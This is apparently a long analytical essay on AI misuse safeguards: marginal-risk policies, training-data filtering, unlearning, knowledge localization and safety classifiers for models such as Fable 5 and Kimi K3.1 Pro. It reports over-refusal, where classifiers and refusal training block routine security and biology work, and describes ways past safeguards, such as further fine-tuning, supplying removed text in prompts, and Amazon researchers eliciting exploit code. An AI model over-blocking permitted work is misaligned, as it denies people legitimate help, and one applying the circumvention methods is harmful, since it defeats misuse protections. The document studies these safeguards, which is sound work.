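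*Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, argues that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month add about 10% between them. The post also suggests that with only a few developers, each must account for a sizeable share of the total. A commenter gave a counter-example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to make it safe. The chance of disaster is then 89.28%, compared with 86.4% if there are two developers. The post's author conceded that the original arithmetic was too simple, but the counter-example strengthens the post's objection to marginal risk, because each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to a risk of 89%.

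This problem already arises in company policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival.

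Williams and colleagues doubt that total risk would stay the same. For that to happen, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Accidents could also increase, because if a second chatbot starts giving dangerous health advice, more people receive it, whatever the first one does. Even if every company judged its own contribution correctly, the least careful company could set the standard for all of them.

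The best reply is that a company acting alone may have no better option. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Withholding a model deprives its users of some benefit, and may prevent very little harm if they can download an equally dangerous one. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Better defences can also lower the baseline danger, so twenty small increases in model capability need not produce a sevenfold increase in successful attacks.

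These replies justify using marginal risk for one company's decision about one release, but not for deciding how much risk society should accept from AI as a whole. A government can restrict all comparable models at once, so it needs to compare a world with those models to a world without them. Using today's best model as the baseline would treat as fixed most of what the government could change.

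One remedy is to set the baseline at a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable, and recommends that developers say whether their baseline includes existing AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's policy suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The policy also commits the company to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, prefer this openness to the company's earlier escape clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk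 was small even when it was not.

Another remedy is to add a fixed limit to the moving comparison. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published such a policy on December 3, 2026, and that it treats hosted access and the release of parameters as separate decisions. Liu's Chinese-language news report *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* (2026) describes three tiers. A model weaker than the best open-weight model in a risk area can be released after ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight model also needs an analysis against absolute "red lines". For a model that also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek will publish the parameters only if the remaining risk is well short of those lines.

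This applies the absolute test to the releases where it matters most, those that would raise the open-weight baseline. It still leaves a gap, because if a rival publishes a stronger model first, a DeepSeek model that would have needed the red-line analysis drops into the lowest tier and no longer needs it.

### Catastrophes of unknown probability

Fraud happens often enough for people to count it, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted pandemics. People who honestly disagree about the risk of such a pandemic can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the prevented harm outweighs the lost benefit.

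Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people send a model 100 billion requests a year, and that a catastrophe would do ten trillion times as much harm as an average request does good. The same filter as before stops 90% of misuses and 5% of uses. It scores 180 if the unfiltered model would cause one catastrophe every 10 years, but 0.18 if it would cause one every 10,000 years. Observers would be slow to learn from experience which estimate was right, because even if the true rate were one every 10 years, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be more than a third.

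It can be easier to work backwards and ask how likely the catastrophe must be for the harm the filter prevents to outweigh the benefit it loses. Here the threshold is one catastrophe every 1,800 years. A supplier then only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that level. But the threshold depends on the figure for harm, so anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify any restriction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI invites companies that think the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to quantify that belief so that others can criticise it. It would be fair to ask the same of people who want restrictions.

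Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers known kinds of risk and not "unknown unknowns", so a new model may score low only because nobody has yet thought of the worst thing it can do.

### Who loses and who gains

The score adds up harm and benefit regardless of who is affected. A million people may each save a minute with an image generator that one person uses to make sexual pictures of a classmate, who gains nothing from the saved minutes. Many people would think it wrong to let enough small conveniences outweigh that harm, but the score doesn't account for this objection unless someone builds it into the values.

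Wrong blocks are also spread unevenly across users. An error rate of 5% could mean that every user loses one request in twenty, or that nine users in ten lose none and the tenth, perhaps a virologist or a security engineer, loses half. The formula treats these two cases alike if the blocked requests are equally valuable on average. But an office worker hardly notices an occasional refusal, while a virologist who loses every second request may stop using the model and so also lose the benefit of the requests it would have answered.

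Marginal risk raises a related problem about responsibility. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that its precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weaker makes much the same argument. The company also earns money from its model, while many of the people at risk from a pandemic are not its customers.

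### Benefits that a weaker model could supply

An analysis that subtracts the harm people could do anyway should also subtract the benefit they could get anyway. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework cannot weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risks. Anderljung and Hazell's formula can include this subtraction in the effect of a block on the uses it catches.

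The filter in the first example scored 180 when the supplier refused blocked requests. The supplier could instead send those requests to a weaker model. If that model does 90% of the job for legitimate users, they lose only a tenth of what they would lose from a refusal. But the weaker model will probably help attackers too. If it gives them half of what they wanted, the filter still prevents half the harm it did before, and the score rises to 900. If it gives attackers 90% of what they wanted, the filter prevents only a tenth of the harm it did before, and the score returns to 180.

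The arrangement works best where ordinary users need much less than attackers do. A student asking about viruses rarely needs the newest model, but a vaccine researcher might, and then the weaker model is a poor substitute for the person whose work matters most. For Hugging Face's staff, the refusals seem to have been mainly an inconvenience. They switched to an open-weight model that was good enough for their analysis, though an attacker could have done the same.

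## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

If developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a model, they would have much less need to screen requests or vet users, and could publish the model's parameters with fewer worries. According to the second premise of the inseparability argument, they cannot do this without losing the benefit too. Developers and researchers have tried to do it at three stages. Before training, they can leave out text on a dangerous subject (data filtering). During training, they can steer what the model learns about the subject into parameters that they later delete (knowledge localization). After training, they can alter the finished model so that it loses the knowledge (unlearning).

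### Facts, skills and reasoning

What a model can do depends on facts, skills and general reasoning. A fact is a specific piece of information, such as the temperature at which a certain bacterium grows best. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task, such as working out why an experiment failed. General reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions, make plans and notice mistakes in any subject.

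Facts should be the easiest to remove, because a model learns a fact from the documents that state it, and a specialised fact may appear in only a few. If the developer leaves those documents out of the training data, the model has no direct way to learn the fact. Skills should be harder to remove, because a model can learn the same skill from many kinds of documents. For example, it can learn to find the faulty step in a procedure from car-repair manuals and software bug reports as well as from laboratory protocols, so leaving out the protocols might weaken the skill only slightly. A model learns general reasoning from almost all of its training data and would be of little use without it.

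O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that leaving scientific text out of the training data produced a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. Earlier researchers had left out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, saw a similar contrast when they altered models that had already been trained. A method designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxic language by only 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

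Facts are also the easiest thing to put back, because a user can include them in a request. The ability to troubleshoot an experiment is harder to supply this way.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues work at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models differed mainly in how much biology the researchers had removed from the training data.

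The researchers' filter had two stages. The first checked each document for terms that seldom appear outside the dangerous subject. Another language model had drawn these terms from 24,453 scientific documents, and there were about 6,000 of them, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the work. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest could go to the second stage, a small AI classifier trained on 198,184 examples to tell the dangerous subject from ordinary biology and other text. It would pass a document that mentions pathogens only to recommend covering a cough, but reject one that lists the steps for creating a pathogen. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model.

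The researchers compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones:

- The "strong filter" used the list of terms alone and removed every document that contained at least two. This was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase that used higher-quality text.
- The "weak filter" treated the main phase in the same way, but in the final phase it let the classifier rescue harmless documents. Removals in that phase fell to 4.96%.

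The researchers designed both filters to err toward removing too much text. They made up the difference with repeated or substitute text, so every model trained on the same amount.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to dangerous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. When they hid the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general tests of knowledge, common sense and language did not fall.

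The researchers then tried to teach the models the removed subject by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about it. The filtered models improved but still did much worse on the subject than the unfiltered one. They resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when that activity relates to the dangerous subject. Even training on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

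Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a short course of further training could run a longer one for little extra money. They expect the shortage of good text to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its tests and datasets, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than that fairly harmless stand-in.

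The experiment is good evidence against the second premise when the harm depends on specialised facts and the benefit is general usefulness. It provides less evidence about the effects on specialists. A vaccine researcher might want exactly the documents the filter removed, and a test of common sense would not measure that loss. The models were also small by current standards, had no training in following instructions, and answered only short test questions.

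### When the user supplies the missing facts

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of scientific papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the summary but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the summaries.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and gave it the relevant text.

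Filtering dangerous text out of training data protects less now that models work as agents with web search, because an agent can fetch the missing text itself. Filtering still protects against a beginner whose model has no search tool and who doesn't know what to look for. It also helps when the dangerous information is secret or hard to find. It does much less against someone who already has the right papers and needs help understanding and applying them, because the model keeps the skills needed to give that help.

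### Weaker results at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin over chance. Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly.

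A stricter threshold hurt performance on harmless subjects, starting with chemistry and biology. Building a good classifier was also harder than it seemed. The classifier that did best on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

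These numbers look much less impressive than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Anthropic's filter targeted harmful text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed anything with two suspicious terms. Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored lower on its dangerous-knowledge test, so there was less to remove.

Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, preferring safety classifiers that screen requests and answers. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse at the company, said that removing only the text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect. He said that removing enough to have a larger effect would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, and that models that do their own research might find the missing information anyway. Wei published no figures, so outsiders cannot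 tell how the broader filter performed or how much useful science it removed.

OpenAI's results with filtering are also discouraging, though harder to interpret. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the company as saying it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. O'Brien described OpenAI's results as negative and found them hard to reconcile with the more positive ones from his own team and from Anthropic's 2025 experiment. Outsiders cannot easily find out why the results differ because, as O'Brien's co-author Stella Biderman complained to Fortune, companies such as OpenAI reveal very little about how they train their models.

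Better filters might improve the trade-off. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier was set to catch 98% of the documents on its target subject, only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. The rest were harmless text that the model could have learned from. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and Stanford avoid some of this waste by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. If a long review article contains one dangerous paragraph, the filter can remove that paragraph and keep the rest.

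### Unlearning and the damage to nearby knowledge

Developers can use unlearning on a model that has already been trained, when it is too late to filter the training data, and it costs far less than training a replacement. The developer assembles a "forget set" of text the model should lose and a "retain set" of text it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, adjusting the parameters to make the dangerous text less probable. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever it processes the forget set, and keeps the activity close to its original pattern on the retain set.

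Such changes tend to damage harmless knowledge in the same field. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons:

- Defensive and offensive work share a vocabulary. A vaccine paper and a plan to enhance a virus use many of the same words.
- The early and middle layers of a model process both kinds of text in much the same way, and the difference becomes clear mostly in later layers.
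- A model stores far more features than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so the same parameters serve unrelated purposes.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether unlearning can separate a concept's harmful uses from its harmless ones. They collected 2,583 pairs of examples, one harmful and one harmless, on 68 subjects such as cybersecurity and disinformation. They taught four models both halves and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. They measured separation by subtracting the harmfulness of a model's answers to harmful questions from the helpfulness of its answers to harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

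On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best method scored 0.31, while a copy trained only on the harmless half scored 0.62. Never learning the harmful half therefore worked much better than removing it afterwards. Gradient ascent suppressed harmful answers well, but it left all four models worse at harmless questions than they were before Kale and Harris taught them either half. The choice of model affected which subjects separated well more than the choice of method did, so a developer could not fix the problem just by picking a better method. The test leaves out the most serious subjects, such as bioterrorism, and models may hold knowledge from their original training differently from knowledge researchers have just added.

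Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared unlearning with refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline. They also tried a method of their own, which marks the dangerous text instead of erasing it. On Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters, they found:

| Treatment | Correct on dangerous biology (WMDP-Bio) | Correct on general knowledge |
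|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Refusal training made the model decline far too many questions, including 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions. RMU did less damage to general knowledge, but the model was less safe than it appeared. When the researchers asked for written answers instead of multiple choice, the model got 91% of the dangerous questions wrong, yet nearly 14% of its answers still contained detail that at least one AI judge rated as usable for harm.

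In marking, researchers put a special marker in front of dangerous sentences during further training, then teach the model to answer a dangerous question when the marker is present and refuse it when the marker is absent. The public version never uses the marker. This model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions, and it refused more selectively in the runs where it had kept more of the dangerous knowledge. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model refuses more precisely when it retains knowledge of the subject it is refusing to discuss.

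If that is right, erasing dangerous knowledge may make it harder for a model to recognise a dangerous request. But marking suits only models that a company hosts on its own servers. Anyone with an open-weight model's parameters could supply the marker or train the refusals away, so its developer needs to remove the knowledge.

Ronchetti tried to remove dangerous knowledge without side effects by identifying the patterns of internal activity that harmless questions produce and allowing only changes that leave those patterns alone. On one model, the share of harmful requests that it answered fell from 17.9% to 1.5%, and it still answered every harmless counterpart. But its score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the method made the model refuse more often without removing much of its knowledge. On another model, Granite, the score on those questions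 fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but general knowledge also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. In every configuration where dangerous knowledge dropped substantially, general knowledge dropped too. This is some of the best evidence for the second premise, although it comes from one method applied to models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

Unlearning is also easier to reverse than filtering. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from small models in several ways and then trained the models on it. The model that had unlearned biology through RMU reached normal performance after 13 million tokens, while a model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million.

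### Two versions from one training run

Shilov and colleagues mainly tested knowledge localization. Their method reserves a few parameters in every layer for the dangerous subject before training starts. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, only the reserved parameters change. For some of the text labelled as safe, the method switches off the reserved parameters so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which removes most of what they held.

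The developer then has two models from one training run, the complete one and one with the subject removed. It could give the complete model to vetted vaccine researchers and the other to everyone else. It could instead filter the data, train a general model, and later train a specialist copy on the removed text, but Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added later may not work as well as knowledge included from the start.

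Localization is also less sensitive to labelling mistakes than filtering. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the model learns from it in full. With localization, the model tends to store what it learns from a missed document in the reserved parameters, because related knowledge is already there. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model performed about as well in Spanish as if it had been trained on fewer than one million tokens of it. The leak was smaller in larger models.

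A more realistic test involved removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, localization removed more biology than filtering did. It also preserved more medicine and chemistry than a strict filter that discarded those subjects to be safe. Localization needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general ability.

The Wikipedia model had only 254 million parameters, and the bilingual one 64 million. *Deep Ignorance* used models 27 times larger than the Wikipedia one, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are more than 10,000 times larger. Both of Shilov's models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP, so the researchers instead measured how well each model predicted text about biology. They also expect that a user could supply the deleted knowledge in a request, as with filtering. Localization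 is a promising answer to the second premise, but nobody yet knows whether it works on a model that people would want to use.

### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger scale, this time to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) says that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do.

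Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by testing how well models could exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%. The cuts therefore met Moonshot's goal for marginal risk, because they lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it.

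Removing the attack material achieved little in absolute terms. The released model fails twice as often as the unfiltered one, but an attacker can usually try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three flaws to work on would exploit at least one 99.3% of the time with the released model, compared with 99.9% with the unfiltered one. The released model also gained almost 48 percentage points over its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed the attack material. Unless the filter missed a lot, most of that gain must have come from something else, probably better programming ability.

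Hacking depends more on skill than answering WMDP's biology questions does, and customers pay for that skill. Finding a vulnerability means reading code closely and noticing where it does something its author did not intend, which is also how a programmer finds an ordinary bug. A published repair often reveals the flaw it fixes. A developer who removed every document that teaches how to find flaws would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the company had a strong commercial reason to protect that result.

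A model also gains much of its programming ability by practicing on problems that software can check, and filtering out documents does not remove what it learns from that practice. After release, an agent can continue practicing by writing an exploit, running it, reading the error message and trying again. In biology, the equivalent feedback usually requires a laboratory and days or weeks of waiting.

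Hacking may still be separable from programming. O'Brien found it plausible that separating them would be difficult, but said he had once expected the same of biology. Marking also kept its advantage over unlearning and refusal training when Lee and colleagues applied it to cybersecurity. But marking controls when a hosted model uses its knowledge, so it would not have helped Moonshot, which was about to publish its model's parameters.

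### The reconstruction objection

A model that can reason might work out what even a perfect filter removed. People discovered every dangerous technique from knowledge that did not include it. A model that has learned ordinary chemistry and reasons well could perhaps do the same, especially if a user described the effect they wanted without naming the weapon. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove the ordinary chemistry or weaken the reasoning, and either would also remove the benefit. On this view, filtering works on today's small research models only because they reason poorly.

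The strength of the objection depends on the kind of knowledge. A model can work out a lot of mathematics and programming by reasoning, because it can check its own conclusions. Reasoning is less effective at recovering facts that scientists established by measurement. It can't reveal the exact conditions in which a particular organism grows, although a good reasoner can narrow the possibilities and suggest which experiment to run. A reconstruction may also contain mistakes that a beginner would not notice. Removing the facts can therefore still slow an attacker down and make failure more likely, but this effect will probably shrink with each new generation of models.

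The experiments with filtered models do not show how well filtering would work on much larger models. If a model with 6.9 billion parameters fails to reconstruct a missing fact, that is little evidence that one with 3 trillion would also fail. Larger models may also need cleaner data. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted text in which the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of dangerous knowledge, a filter that misses a fixed share of dangerous documents will protect a large model less well than a small one, because more of them will remain in its larger training set.

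In practice, a model with web access has little need to reconstruct what it can look up, and this changed O'Brien's mind about his own result. In the summer of 2025 he argued that if an attacker can search for the missing information, a filtered model adds little, because the attacker could have used the search engine directly. By autumn 2026 he thought he had based this argument too much on the chatbots of the time. Although he knows how to program, a group of AI agents automating his experiments around the clock had helped him enormously. A person who can find the right documents may likewise gain a great deal from a model that reads them and carries out the work.

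O'Brien now worries that his paper was too optimistic. He still thinks filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, but he considers it insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can train them further or give them the missing text. A robust method would also have to stop the model from reasoning about dangerous material that a user supplies, and he thinks finding one will take new science rather than more filtering. A company that hosts its own model can also try to recognise and block the supplied text, since it has to pass through the company's servers.

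## Filtering requests and answers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block requests and answers that would put it to harmful use. This works only if the content of an exchange gives some sign of the harm it could do. The third premise of the inseparability argument is that it does not. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good test of this premise because the company has published its filtering categories and its reasons, and has revised the filters several times. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

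### How a safety classifier works

The filters are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. To build one, developers first write rules for what to block and what to let through. Anthropic calls these rules the classifier's constitution.

The developer then needs examples of both allowed and prohibited exchanges to train the classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, describes this step for cybersecurity. The company started with exchanges that broke the rules and added variations that imitated the evasion attempts it worried about most. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by agents, since these make large-scale abuse possible.

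A trained classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to block. In an invented example, a high threshold catches 90 of 100 harmful requests and blocks 50 of 10,000 harmless ones, while a lower threshold catches 98 and blocks 600. The high threshold produces roughly one wrong block for every two catches, but lowering it adds almost 70 wrong blocks for each extra catch. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the rules or the examples and retrain the classifier.

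Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe (a detector that reads the model's internal activity) screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged traffic, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the original Fable 5, a blocked request in the company's own apps goes to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted for rerouting.

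Fable 5.1's classifiers fired throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such tasks. The classifiers therefore limit an attacker to the abilities of an older model, which has its own safeguards.

### Four kinds of cybersecurity request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

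| Category | Someone who does this work | What Fable 5's filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A criminal who writes ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays | Blocks it |
| High-risk dual use | A penetration tester whom a company pays to break into its own systems | Blocks it |
| Low-risk dual use | An analyst who surveys which systems are visible from the internet | Allows much of it but blocks a large fraction |
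| Benign | A programmer who repairs a known flaw | Allows it, apart from mistakes |

The two outer categories are the best evidence against the third premise. Hardly anyone needs working ransomware for a good purpose, and a criminal gains little from help fixing a flaw. However, Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding from security software. It prohibits them anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

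Anthropic accepts that the content of a high-risk dual-use request is not enough to determine whether the request is legitimate. A penetration tester imitates an attacker as closely as possible, so the two differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The company expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

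The scheme also leaves out some harms. It prohibits phishing that delivers malicious software, but its classifiers do not cover fraud that involves no such software. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded subjects and does not consider others harmful.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for the margin. Blocking doubtful requests makes the company more confident of catching the harmful ones, and someone who gets slightly past the filter probably still reaches something harmless. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It expected complaints but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

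Complaints came quickly. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so by the company's standard these were false positives. The company said fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting, but that figure includes sessions from people who never do security work.

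Researchers at Amazon reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report led to the model's temporary withdrawal in June. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

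This was a poor trade in terms of marginal risk, because programmers lost some help while an attacker could have found the same flaws with several other models. The main benefit may have been reassuring the US government, which lifted its restrictions on the model at the end of the month.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a flaw can be the first step in a repair or an attack, but Anthropic treats searching for flaws more leniently than writing exploits because it thinks defenders gain more from the search. Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly does more good than harm, and the US government agrees. A defender who knows about a flaw can usually fix it without writing an exploit, but an attacker needs one.

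Finding flaws can still lead to harm. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports of flaws or by studying the fixes. It therefore added a second condition to the filter on the original Fable 5. The filter was meant to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models could find, and to block searches for complex flaws that usually only top experts find.

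This second condition applied the idea of marginal risk to individual requests. It hurt defenders, who could use Fable 5 to find flaws that their existing tools would find anyway, but not the flaws that made the new model worth having. It must also have been hard to apply, because a request to check a program can look the same whether the program contains an obvious mistake or an obscure one, and nobody knows which until the search is over.

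With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its filter so that anyone can use the model to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. The filter still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that customers receive. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the binary, so the material a user submits is a clue to which one the user is.

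Having a program's source code is an imperfect clue that someone's intentions are legitimate. Anyone can download the source code of open-source software, including people who want to attack the companies that run it. And a hospital that buys a program without its source code may have good reason to examine the binary, as Anthropic admits some people do.

Anthropic's tests of the unfiltered model support the decision to allow searching and block exploitation. In one test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials. Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that the public can already use to search source code, found them in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 achieved the highest grade of exploitation on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In another test, which used known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52%.

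So most of the extra help the newer model would give an attacker seems to be in exploiting flaws, which the filter still blocks. The evidence is weaker for rare and difficult flaws, because the open-source test used programs that people already knew how to crash.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the new cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false positives than the old ones. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session. Part of the improvement comes from the rule change, which allows searches that the filters used to block on purpose. The rest should come from better recognition of defensive work, although Fable 5.1 still blocks more of it than Opus 5 does.

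Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and binary scanning still go to an Opus model. This matters most to defenders who have more flaws than they have time to fix. A working exploit shows which flaws are urgent, and a security team without access to the unfiltered model has to get that evidence from a weaker model or by hand.

### Biology before and after August 2026

Anthropic began with a much blunter filter, intentionally blocking almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. Its tests suggested that the model outperformed experts at some complex tasks and could give an attacker abilities unavailable elsewhere. The company said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

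This first filter separated biology from other subjects but did little to separate harmful from beneficial biology. Programmers and lawyers got the new model sooner, but this disadvantaged people with questions about their health. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task and reports that the over-blocking became a running joke.

Over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On August 7 it announced that the revision had cut biology-related reroutings by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and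 molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The 85% figure does not by itself show that the classifier became more accurate, because a more lenient threshold would also have reduced reroutings. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flags harmful requests and dual-use research, but did not publish how often the classifier misses them.

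The improvement also came mostly from easy cases. In September Anthropic said the same 85% drop was in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. A question about a blood test doesn't look much like a request to redesign a virus, so better rules could separate the two. The same method may achieve much less within virology, where a vaccine developer and an attacker could need the same experiment.

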